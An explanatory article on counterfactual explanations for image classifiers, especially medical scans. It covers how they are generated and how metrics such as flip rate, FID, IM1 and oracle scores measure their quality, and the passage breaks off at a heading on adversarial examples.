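# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers: how they are generated and checked, with medical imaging as the hard case

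## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is an altered copy of an image that the classifier assigns to a different class. People make such copies to find out what the classifier's decision depended on. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from brain imaging. A classifier labels one slice of a magnetic resonance scan "no tumour". The researchers change the pixel values in a small patch of the slice and leave the rest alone, and the classifier then labels the slice "tumour".

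The patient did have a tumour, which a human annotator had outlined on the original scan and the classifier had missed. The altered copy shows what sort of edit, and how large, was enough to change the classifier's decision. It is not a corrected picture of the patient's brain, because the tumour was already in the original scan and the edit added no information about the brain. Kelly and colleagues note that a small change that looks nothing like disease may also be enough, and that this is the kind of discrepancy they want to expose.

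### Scores, boundaries and target classes

An image classifier is a trained model that takes an image and returns a number, called a score, for each possible class. To a computer, the image is also a list of numbers. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). Many classifiers convert their scores into probabilities that add up to one. If there are only two classes, a single score is enough, and a threshold turns it into a decision, for instance "tumour" above zero and "no tumour" below. The images whose score is exactly on the threshold make up the decision boundary, which an image has to cross for the decision to change.

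The target class is the class that the altered image is meant to receive. If there are more than two classes, someone has to choose the target, and the choice affects the explanation. Turning a handwritten 7 into a 3 takes different strokes from turning it into a 1, so the question "Why is this a 7?" needs to include an alternative, such as "rather than a 3". In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues tested five methods on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using every possible target class. They concluded that testing with a single target class gives an incomplete and possibly misleading picture of how well a method works.

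### The formulation of 2017

The idea is older than its use on images. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on documents, in which Martens and Provost explained why a model had labelled a website as adult content by finding the words whose removal would change the label. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the general formulation, in a discussion of automated decisions and European data protection law. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000, and the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The applicant learns that income mattered and how much more would have been enough, without having to know about the millions of internal quantities in the bank's model. The paper takes its guiding idea, the closest possible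 world in which the outcome is different, from the philosopher David Lewis.

In mathematical form, let x be the original input, f the classifier, y′ the score that the altered input should reach, and x′ the altered input. One looks for the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target and is zero when the score of x′ equals y′. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered input and the original. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to the target. The optimisation routine can be the same one that trained the classifier, but here it adjusts the input while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Because the search may stop at a solution that is best only among nearby ones, they start it from several random points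 and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations of the same decision.

The formula does not specify how to measure distance. As a first choice, they suggest adding up the absolute changes in all features, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median absolute difference between the feature's values in the data and their median. This scales each change by how much that feature typically varies.

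### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier sees only two features, a and b, and computes the score 2a + b − 4. A positive score means "tumour". The point (1, 1) has the score 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the classifier returns "no tumour". The decision boundary is the line 2a + b = 4.

If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest way to the boundary runs at right angles to it, in the direction (2, 1), and reaches it at (1.4, 1.2), since 2.8 + 1.2 = 4. This raises a by 0.4 and b by 0.2, so the explanation is "a and b were both somewhat too low". If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, that point is 0.6 away. Each unit of a raises the score by 2 and each unit of b by only 1, so the shortest route now changes only a, and the nearest point is (1.5, 1), at a distance of 0.5. The explanation becomes "a was too low", with no mention of b, although the classifier is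 the same.

The weights matter as much as the type of distance. If the median absolute deviation in the data is 4 for b and 1 for a, and each change is divided by its feature's deviation, raising b from 1 to 2 gives a distance of only 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the change in a. The explanation then becomes "b was too low".

The same example shows what λ is for. With the squared straight-line distance, a target score of 0 and λ = 1, the minimum lies at about (1.33, 1.17), where the score is still −0.17. With λ = 10 the score is −0.02. For any fixed λ the search stops a little short, because the last bit of progress towards the target costs more in distance than it saves in penalty. (A score of exactly 0 is also only the boundary itself, so in practice one aims slightly beyond it.)

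Wachter and colleagues found with real data that the choice of distance changes the counterfactual. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and asked what would have to differ for the prediction to be average. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the plain squared distance gave an impossible grade-point average of −1.6. Grade points span a few units and exam scores span dozens, so a large change in grade-point average added little to the distance. With the weighted sum of absolute changes, the grade-point average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

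Pixels share one scale, but a distance measure still has to be chosen. Minimising the straight-line distance tends to spread a faint change over the whole image, while minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to concentrate it in a few pixels. Neither measure takes into account which pixels make up a lung or a tumour.

### How it differs from a saliency map

The saliency map is a more familiar way to explain an image classifier. It is a heat map over the image that shows the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel. The gradient is how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) covers saliency maps alongside Grad-CAM, which builds a coarser map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Both methods give the viewer a set of highlighted regions.

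In the example above, the gradient is (2, 1) everywhere, so the map would show a as twice as important as b. It would look the same for the point (0, 0), where the score is −4 and a alone would have to rise to 2 to change the decision. The map doesn't show how far a point is from the boundary, or what the change would look like. A bright patch over the left lung directs a radiologist there, but doesn't indicate whether a denser shadow, a smaller one, or none would have led to a different answer.

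Counterfactual explanations differ most from attribution methods when the decision is negative. Attribution methods assign credit to parts of the input, and many do so by covering parts of an image to find the part responsible for the decision. Kelly and colleagues observe that this suits "tumour" much better than "no tumour", where there is no tumour to locate. A counterfactual explanation can still describe what the image would have had to contain for the classifier to output "tumour".

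Counterfactuals can also miss features that affect a decision, because each one shows only one way across the decision boundary and there are usually many. Wachter and colleagues use race as an example. If the closest counterfactual changes a person's race, the decision depended on race, but if it leaves race unchanged, the decision may or may not have depended on it. Likewise, a region of a scan that stays unchanged may or may not have affected the classification.

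### Explaining a classifier and predicting a patient's scan

The word "counterfactual" has an older use in the study of cause and effect, and in medicine the two uses are easy to confuse. A causal counterfactual is the image that the same subject would have given if some fact about them had been different. One example, from *CF-Seg* (2025), a paper on outlining organs in diseased scans, is a patient's scan as it would look without the disease. This kind of counterfactual is about the patient and doesn't depend on any classifier.

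Answering it requires a model of what causes what. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) sets one out for chest X-rays. In this model, age affects whether fluid has collected around the lungs. The fluid affects whether the patient stands or lies down for the picture, because sicker patients are less mobile. All of these, together with sex, affect the image. The calculation follows three steps devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Abduction infers from the actual scan whatever is particular to this patient beyond the listed facts. Action sets one fact to a new value, such as "no fluid". Prediction then runs the model forward with the patient's particulars unchanged. The result depends on the causal assumptions, and no real scan exists to check it against.

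Shmueli and colleagues contrast causal inference with explaining a classifier. In causal inference, the researcher chooses an "if", such as a treatment, and wants to know the "then" that follows. When explaining a classifier, the researcher starts with the "then", which is the target class, and searches for an "if" that produces it. Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations describe only how a decision depends on its inputs, which need not match how the world works, so they do not use a causal model.

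A counterfactual can describe a classifier correctly but be wrong as a prediction about the patient. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists chest drains among the known shortcuts, features that go with a diagnosis in the training data without being signs of the disease. If a classifier relies entirely on the drain, its closest counterfactual for an X-ray showing a collapsed lung and a drain erases the drain and leaves the lung collapsed. The classifier then returns "no collapsed lung". This counterfactual is correct about the classifier and reveals a serious flaw in it. It would be absurd as a prediction about the patient, because removing a drain does not cure a collapsed lung.

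The causal counterfactual shows the same patient as if the lung had never collapsed. The lung fills the chest, and the tube is gone because no doctor would have inserted one. The classifier's answer also changes for this image. The image is a better picture of the patient but explains the classifier less well, because a viewer sees two differences from the original and cannot tell which one changed the answer.

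Work on medical images does not always separate claims about the classifier from claims about the patient. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) proposes to explain a diagnosis by comparing how a scan looks with what it "should look like", and *A latent diffusion approach to visual attribution in medical imaging* describes translating abnormal images into their "normal counterparts" for a clinician to inspect. Both phrases make claims about the patient, which a change in the classifier's output cannot support. Three questions need separate answers: whether the classifier's decision changed, whether the altered image looks real, and whether this patient's scan would have looked like that without the disease.

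### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

The 2017 formula does not require the altered image to look realistic. If the search changes pixels directly, it can produce an adversarial example, an image changed so slightly that people see no difference but the classifier gives a different answer. Wachter and colleagues recognized this risk and wrote that coming from a "possible world" matters at least as much as being close to the original. The usual remedy is to add a generator, a second model that has learned from many real images what images of that kind look like. Three designs for doing this are common.

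An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt image resemble the original, so the list has to keep whatever distinguishes one image from another. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for children's doctors, explains that a short list can be enough because chest X-rays vary far less than all possible pictures of the same size. A chest X-ray may show many different findings, but it will never show a bird or a train. The space of these lists is called the latent space. A variational autoencoder also forces the lists to follow a normal distribution, so a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible image. Its images tend to be blurry, which *Generative Models for Medical Image Creation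 and Translation* attributes to averaging over many possible outputs.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained with opposing objectives. A generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image. A discriminator D takes a real or generated image and estimates the probability that it is real. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* gives the training objective as the average of log D(x) over real images x, plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random z. The discriminator raises this quantity by rating real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and the generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. GANs can produce very detailed images, but they are hard to train, and according to *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data* the range of images they produce can be narrow.

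A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, noise is gradually added to real images until nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to reverse the process, typically by estimating the noise in a noisy image. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The name comes from physics, where diffusion is the gradual mixing of substances through random molecular motion. *Generative AI and foundation models in medical image* notes that the image services DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney work this way.

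These models were invented for other purposes and have to be adapted to explain classifiers. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues) describes the common adaptations. With an autoencoder, one edits the short list of numbers that represents the image before decoding it. With a GAN, one supplies the original image along with the target class. With a diffusion model, one adds noise to the original and uses the classifier to guide the model as it removes the noise.

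### Who wants such images

Auditors want to find a model's faults before it does harm. For them, a counterfactual that erases a drain or darkens an irrelevant corner of the scan is a success, even if it looks odd. Kelly and colleagues argue that an auditor learns most from an image that is close to the original and that the classifier accepts as the target class, and that this need not be the most realistic image.

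Other people want to understand one decision. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. The last aim hardly applies to images, because a patient can't change the pixels of a scan the way an applicant might raise their income. The other two still apply. For example, a radiologist who sees that removing a hospital's marker from the corner of the film makes the diagnosis disappear has a good reason to overrule that diagnosis. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find their counterfactuals useful for auditing to future work.

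Counterfactual images might also teach people to see a difference, for instance by showing a trainee the same scan with and without the early signs of a disease. This use is the most demanding, because the classifier has to be right about the disease for reasons that a person can see and reuse. The image with the erased drain is valuable to an auditor, but it would teach a trainee to look for tubes instead of signs of the disease.

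## What makes a counterfactual good, and how each quality is measured

Under the 2017 formula, the altered image should reach the target class and stay close to the original. Later researchers added more criteria. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, list six properties: validity, plausibility, proximity, sparsity, diversity and faithfulness (also called fidelity). Each property has scores that measure it, but a counterfactual that a person would reject can still score well on any of them.

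Much of the early evidence for this comes from Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*. They ran three methods and looked for cases where the scores disagreed with visual inspection. The first, a gradient method, is close to the 2017 formula. The second, from Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, also pulls the image towards a typical member of the target class. The third uses an invertible network, which classifies images when run forwards and generates them when run backwards. Because the third method is their own earlier work and explains a different classifier from the other two, they present the results as a test of the scores, not a comparison of the methods.

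The study used three sets of images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CelebA-HQ contains faces with 40 labels such as "smiling". FakeMNIST is an artificial set in which the label depends only on a few pixels in the top left corner, not on the digit shown.

### Validity

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier assigns it to the target class. The flip rate is the fraction of attempts that produce a valid counterfactual.

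Researchers count successes in different ways. Hvilshøj and colleagues describe their score as the share of images that reach the target class, but their formula counts every image whose class changed. By that formula, a 7 that should have become a 3 but became a 9 is a success. Success rates also depend on how researchers treat searches that run out of time. For one method that Kareem and colleagues tested, turning a 4 into a 9 succeeded in 57% of attempts if timeouts counted as failures, and in 78% if timeouts were left out.

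A high flip rate is also weak evidence of quality. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared five methods on pictures of animals and found flip rates between 92% and 98%. REVISE, which searches a generator's latent space, had the highest rate, but they judged every REVISE image they displayed to be an adversarial example. To separate the methods, they added a "semantic margin", which is positive when a counterfactual lies among real images of the target class, as represented by a network trained to resist adversarial examples. REVISE scored −0.48 and their own method scored 0.74.

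A low flip rate can also make the other scores misleading, because researchers usually calculate them only on the successful attempts. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, tested a method called ACE on synthetic pictures of squares. It flipped only 3.4% of them, but on those few it scored 99.5% for sparsity and 100% on one of the tests of fidelity.

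### Proximity

Proximity means that the altered image is close to the original under a stated distance. The sum of the absolute changes and the straight-line distance are usually called L1 and L2:

L1 = Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² )

In an image of 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a new stroke that turns 100 black pixels white has an L1 distance of 100 and an L2 distance of 10. A haze that brightens every pixel by 0.01 also has an L1 distance of 100, but its L2 distance is only 1. Nobody would see the haze, and by L2 it is ten times closer to the original image than the stroke is. A haze ten times fainter would be closer by L1 as well.

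Hvilshøj and colleagues show the consequence with two counterfactuals for a handwritten 7 whose target class is 9. One still looks like a 7 and the other looks like a 9, yet the first scores better by an order of magnitude on the sum of L1 and L2.

Two other measures try to come nearer to what people see. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the images window by window. With μ for the mean brightness in a window, σ² for its variance, σₓₓ′ for the covariance between the two images, and small constants c₁ and c₂ to avoid dividing by zero, it is

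SSIM = (2μₓμₓ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μₓ′² + c₁)(σₓ² + σₓ′² + c₂))

averaged over all windows. Identical images score 1. A haze hardly changes the pattern inside a window, so SSIM stays high, while scrambling the pattern lowers it. SSIM has its own oddities: shifting a finely textured picture by a pixel or two can lower the score a lot, although a viewer would call it the same picture.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a network trained for another purpose and measures how much the network's internal activations differ. A low value means the images are similar. Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as matching human perception well, but their own results show that a method can have a low value and still rarely reach the target class. On MNIST, REVISE had the lowest L1 distance of all the methods and CEM had the lowest LPIPS, but REVISE reached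 the target class only 2% of the time and CEM 3%. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect adversarial changes. For REVISE, a simpler explanation is that it barely altered most of the images, since an adversarial example would have changed the classifier's answer.

LPIPS also inherits the weaknesses of the network inside it. In a comparison by Zaher and colleagues, a method called RSGD scored as much closer to the originals than REVISE on standard LPIPS (0.61 against 0.85). When they used a version of LPIPS built on a network that resists adversarial examples, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.67.

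### Sparsity

A sparse counterfactual differs from the original in few regions or features. Counting changed pixels measures sparsity poorly, because what a person would call one change, such as lighter hair, can alter thousands of pixels. For faces, researchers therefore count changed attributes, such as "smiling" or "wearing lipstick". A separate network estimates the probability of each attribute in both images, and an attribute counts as changed if its probability crosses a threshold, typically 0.5. The average count is called the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC).

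The count is crude because it depends on a threshold, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change while a much larger drop from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) raises a more serious objection. If the classifier has learned to associate smiling with lipstick, a counterfactual that accurately reflects the classifier will change both, and the extra change will worsen the method's MNAC score even though the classifier is at fault. A related score, the correlation difference, compares how strongly the target attribute correlates with every other attribute in the original images and in the counterfactuals.

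Bender and colleagues avoid the threshold. They write Δ for the list of attribute changes and define

sparsity = 1 − average(|Δ|) / max(|Δ|)

where the average leaves out the largest change. If the changes are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the average of the last three is 0.067 and the sparsity is about 0.92. Dividing all four changes by 100 leaves the score the same, so a change too faint to see can be as "sparse" as a decisive one.

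Counterfactual transition, COUT, combines sparsity with validity. One pastes pixels from the counterfactual into the original in batches, beginning with those that changed most, and records the classifier's probabilities for the target class and the original class after each batch. COUT is the area under the target-class curve minus the area under the original-class curve, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose there are two batches, and the target probability goes from 0.1 to 0.8 to 0.9 while the original class goes from 0.9 to 0.2 to 0.1. The areas are 0.65 and 0.35, so COUT is 0.3. If the target probability had been only 0.2 after the first batch, and the original class still at 0.8, COUT would be −0.3. A high value means that the largest pixel changes produced most of the shift in the classifier's probabilities. But COUT depends only on the classifier's output, so a handful of adversarial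 pixels that flip the decision at once would score very well.

### Plausibility

A plausible counterfactual looks like a real image of its kind. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception distance, FID, which compares two sets of images. A network called Inception V3 turns each image into a list of features, and one calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features for each set:

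FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature the formula shrinks to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². In other words, FID is low if the two sets have similar averages and a similar spread. (Inception V3 learned from everyday photographs, which makes it a doubtful judge of scans.)

When FID compares original images with counterfactuals made from those same images, a method that changes nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Split FID (sFID) addresses this by dividing the images into two halves. It compares the counterfactuals made from the first half with the untouched originals of the second, does the reverse, and averages the two scores. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) repeats the split ten times.

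Even when the images are split, FID doesn't compare each counterfactual with its original. Hvilshøj and colleagues point out that a generator could therefore score well by ignoring its input and producing realistic but unrelated images. In their tests on MNIST, using features from a small digit classifier instead of Inception, the gradient method scored 50 and the invertible network 91 (lower is better), although people would find the target digit harder to recognise in the gradient method's images. On faces, the scores were consistent with how the images look, at 206 for the gradient method and 98 for the invertible network.

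Van Looveren and Klaise wanted a score for single images, and a stricter standard: a counterfactual 3 should resemble real 3s, and not just digits in general. They train one autoencoder on the target class only (AEₜ), one on the original class only (AEₒ) and one on all classes (AE). An autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Their two scores are

IM1 = ‖x′ − AEₜ(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AEₒ(x′)‖² + ε)

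IM2 = ‖AEₜ(x′) − AE(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Low values are better for both. An IM1 below 1 means that the target-class autoencoder rebuilds the image better than the original-class one. In their example, a 5 that the classifier now takes for a 3, but that still looks like a 5, has an IM1 of 1.81. Another 5, turned into a readable 6, has 1.04.

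Both scores can easily mislead. Hvilshøj and colleagues changed a 1 into a 7 and into a 0. The results looked equally realistic, but the 7 got an IM1 twice as good, perhaps because a 0 has more white pixels to get wrong. An almost completely black image got a better IM2 than a legible 8, because it contains hardly anything to reconstruct. On faces, the three methods had IM1 values of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.03, which are too close to tell good from bad, and the method with the most realistic images had the worst value. The two scores can also disagree. *DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows digits that look less realistic and have a worse IM2 but a better IM1.

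IM2 scores depend even on the pixel scale. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and again from 0 to 1, retraining the autoencoders each time. The invertible network had a better IM2 than the prototype method on both scales, but its score on the second (1.47, after multiplying by 100) was worse than the prototype method's on the first (0.53). Comparing scores from papers that use different scales could therefore reverse the ranking. Hvilshøj and colleagues found published IM2 values that differ by about a factor of ten, probably in part for this reason.

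### Diversity

Since there are usually many ways across the decision boundary, a method may offer several counterfactuals for one image. Diversity means that they differ from one another. Bender and colleagues generate two for each image, write the attribute changes as Δ₁ and Δ₂, and calculate

diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of changes. Two counterfactuals that both lighten the hair score about 0. If one lightens the hair and the other removes a beard, the score is about 1. Others have used the LPIPS distance between the two images, which makes LPIPS a measure of diversity in one paper, of closeness in another (Zaher and colleagues) and of sparsity in a third (Chowdhury and colleagues).

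Researchers also define diversity differently. Chowdhury and colleagues call their method's outputs diverse because it can produce one image with a target probability of 0.6 and another with 0.7. Both images lie on the same straight line through the classifier's features, so measuring diversity by angle in that feature space would give zero.

Edits can also differ from one another and still be useless. When Bender and colleagues switched off the generator in their method, diversity fell only from 95.5% to 74.8%, but the share of prediction flips that also worked on a copy of the classifier fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. Most of the varied images the method still produced were adversarial.

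### Fidelity

Fidelity means that the visible changes are the ones the classifier responds to. It is the hardest quality to score because nobody has a list of those changes to check against. Adversarial changes tend to work on only one model, and most tests rely on this. If a counterfactual also changes a second model's prediction, it has probably changed a real feature of the image.

Hvilshøj and colleagues train another classifier, the "oracle", and report the share of counterfactuals on which it agrees with the original classifier. On MNIST, this oracle score was 93% for the invertible network, 73% for the gradient method and 38% for the prototype method. But the score depends heavily on the oracle. With the other pixel scale and a retrained oracle, the gradient method's score for the same images dropped to 48%.

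They also propose a label variation score for images with several labels. A separate oracle for each label gives its probabilities before and after the change, and the score is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Adding makeup to a face should change the output of the "makeup" oracle, may reasonably change that of the "lipstick" oracle, and should not change that of the "smiling" oracle. On FakeMNIST, the invertible network's counterfactuals changed the output of the oracle for the corner pixels, while the score for the digit oracle was zero. The other two methods altered the digit, which is irrelevant to the label.

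An independent oracle can wrongly reject a counterfactual when the classifier relies on a shortcut. For the X-ray classifier that relies only on the chest drain, erasing the drain is a faithful counterfactual, but an oracle that relies on the lung will not change its answer, so the counterfactual will count as a failure. Bender and colleagues avoid this problem by training the second model to imitate the first, starting from different random weights, so that it should rely on drains too. Their non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the imitation. On faces with a small copyright tag added as a shortcut, a diffusion method called DiME flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips also flipped the imitation.

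Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) concede in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that even this test can fail, because a universal adversarial pattern, one that fools many models at once, would pass it.

A check that needs less computation is to blur the counterfactual, which should destroy faint adversarial changes, and then classify it again. On pictures of clothing, Chowdhury and colleagues find that 99% of their method's earliest counterfactuals, those just past the decision boundary, keep their class after blurring. But they call most of the examples they inspect from this same set adversarial, so blurring evidently misses some adversarial changes.

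### Does a counterfactual have to look real?

Bender and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on the wrong qualities. Most methods try to make the image look good and the change small. Bender and colleagues say these are the right goals for an image editor, but an explanation has a different purpose. They adapt three criteria for the content of an explanation from a list that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules. Fidelity requires an explanation to describe what the system really does. For counterfactual images, they take this to mean that the changes are plausible and the classifier responds to them robustly. Understandability requires the explanation to suit the person who receives it, which they translate into changing few features at a time. Sufficiency requires enough information to act on, which they translate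 into a varied set of counterfactuals.

It follows that a rough image that shows the feature the classifier used is more useful than a polished one that hides it, and that the smallest change is often not the clearest. The first point is close to Kelly and colleagues' view of what auditors need. The second applies when, for example, a classifier places a face almost exactly between "smiling" and "serious". Faint changes to unrelated pixels are then enough to change the label, and a search for the smallest change will find them. Changing the mouth decisively and leaving the rest alone is a bigger edit, but a viewer can understand it.

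Van Looveren and Klaise argue for realism with an example about house prices. A model values a house below £500,000, and the owner asks what would raise the value above that. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space would be enough, but the resulting house looks nothing like those that sell for more than £500,000, so Van Looveren and Klaise do not consider this sparse answer a good explanation. They are surely right for an owner planning an extension, but the unrealistic house is more useful to someone auditing the model, because it shows that the model raises its valuation for bedrooms that don't fit in the building. A method that requires realistic houses would increase the floor area too, which would hide this fault.

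Bender and colleagues' own experiment provides a better argument for realism. Without the generator, as described above, most of their flips stopped working on the imitation, and their counterfactuals became much less useful for repairing a faulty classifier. A generator that keeps the search among realistic images rules out many adversarial changes, so some realism is needed to get fidelity at all. But the more realistic of two images isn't necessarily the more faithful one.

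### Five methods, nine networks and every target class

Kareem and colleagues used many of these scores to compare five methods in their study of target classes. They trained six networks on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and gave each method 100 images to alter. Alibi-CF follows the 2017 formula without a generator. Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit search the latent space of a GAN, and C-Min-Edit also penalises distance from the original. PIECE uses the same GAN and changes the features that would be unusual in the target class. Alibi-Proto-CF is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method.

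They also introduced a measure of plausibility from geography. Moran's I describes whether neighbouring places have similar values:

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, x̄ is their mean value, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of the wᵢⱼ. A value near 1 means similar pixels cluster together, 0 means a random arrangement, and −1 means light and dark alternate. For a single row of four pixels, the pattern 1, 1, 0, 0 gives 0.33 and the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives −1. Real digits consist of connected strokes, so they score fairly high. In one example, an original 7 scored 0.72, and the 3 that alibi-Proto-CF made from it scored 0.45, mainly because of a checkerboard pattern in one corner.

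These are the averages for MNIST. The success ratio covers all attempts, while the other columns cover only the successful ones. "Similarity to target class" is the average SSIM between the counterfactual and real images of that class.

| Method | Success ratio (higher is better) | L2 (lower) | IM1 (lower) | IM2 (lower) | Similarity to target class (higher) | Moran's I (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
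| C-Min-Edit | 0.69 | 15.70 | 3.31 | 0.109 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 0.67 | 23.71 | 1.08 | 0.253 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 15.84 | 3.46 | 0.108 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| alibi-CF | 0.61 | 5.42 | 1.60 | 0.111 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| PIECE | 0.27 | 15.49 | 3.03 | 0.088 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

Alibi-Proto-CF is the most plausible method by IM1 but the least plausible by the three other plausibility measures, and it also makes the largest changes. On CIFAR-10, too, it has the best IM1, the largest L2 and the lowest Moran's I. This is less surprising given that the same paper introduced both the method and IM1. The method uses an autoencoder to steer the image towards the target class, and IM1 uses autoencoders to check whether the image reached that class.

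PIECE ranks first or ties for first on three of the four plausibility measures, but those results cover only the 27% of its attempts that succeeded. Its success also depended on the pair of classes. It turned 57% of the 4s into 9s but only 9% of the 7s into 6s. If one successful target per image were enough, PIECE's success ratio would be 79% and alibi-Proto-CF's would be 100%.

The metrics are also weakly correlated across individual images. Over nearly 23,000 MNIST counterfactuals, the rank correlation with similarity to the target class was 0.014 for IM1 and 0.26 for Moran's I. A good Moran's I score can also be misleading. On this metric, alibi-CF scores nearly as well as the GAN-based methods, and Kareem and colleagues think this is because its images have hardly changed from the originals.

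The comparison between methods is a little rough because the two alibi methods used a different software library from the other three. The researchers therefore had to train most of the networks twice, and the two versions' accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by up to about five percentage points.

### How practice has changed since 2021

Hvilshøj and colleagues recommended reporting several scores together, including FID for realism and either the label variation score or the oracle score. Reporting several scores has since become common. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* and *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* both use flip rate, COUT, FID, sFID and several measures of closeness, and the second paper also uses vision-language models to judge the results in place of people. Neither paper uses IM1 or IM2.

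Using more metrics doesn't help much if they share a weakness. Chowdhury and colleagues found that L1, LPIPS and FID rank methods in similar order, and an image that has barely changed can score well on all three. Zaher and colleagues responded by rebuilding FID and LPIPS on networks that resist adversarial examples. REVISE's images scored as more realistic than VSGD's on ordinary FID (18.5 against 23.5, where lower is better) but less realistic on the robust version (50.1 against 46.7). Zaher and colleagues' own method scored best on both, as expected, since it also uses robust features to guide its changes.

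Bender and colleagues went further in the 2026 paper. Their main comparison has no column for FID, LPIPS or pixel distance. The number they look at first is the gain, which measures whether counterfactuals help to repair a classifier with a known shortcut. A teacher picks out the counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut. These go into the training set with their original labels, and the researchers retrain the classifier and test it on real images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class:

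gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

An increase in accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% removes 0.8 of the 3.6 percentage points of error, a gain of about 22%. This gain is considered first, then randomly chosen examples, and last sparsity, diversity and the other measures, which are treated as necessary but not sufficient.

The two measures can rank methods differently. On a hair-colour task, the group's 2025 method produced more flips that worked on other models than its 2026 method (96.5% against 58.9%), but a smaller gain from retraining (23.4% against 35.5%). Adversarial changes can raise a flip rate but not the gain, because they are no use for retraining.

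Researchers can measure the gain only for a shortcut they already know about, and it shows whether the images are useful for retraining, not whether a person would understand them. The gain also depends on the teacher, which in most of these tests was another classifier trained without the shortcut. When the teacher judged whole groups of similar edits instead of single images, the gain on the hair-colour task fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, even though the counterfactuals were made the same way.

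## Changing pixels directly, and the problem of adversarial examples

The most direct way to make a counterfactual image is to adjust its pixels to minimise the 2017 formula. A program computes how the formula's value would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, changes every pixel slightly to lower that value, and repeats until the classifier returns the target class. The result often looks exactly like the original image. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) warn in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based methods are prone to producing such adversarial examples.

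### How an invisible change moves the score

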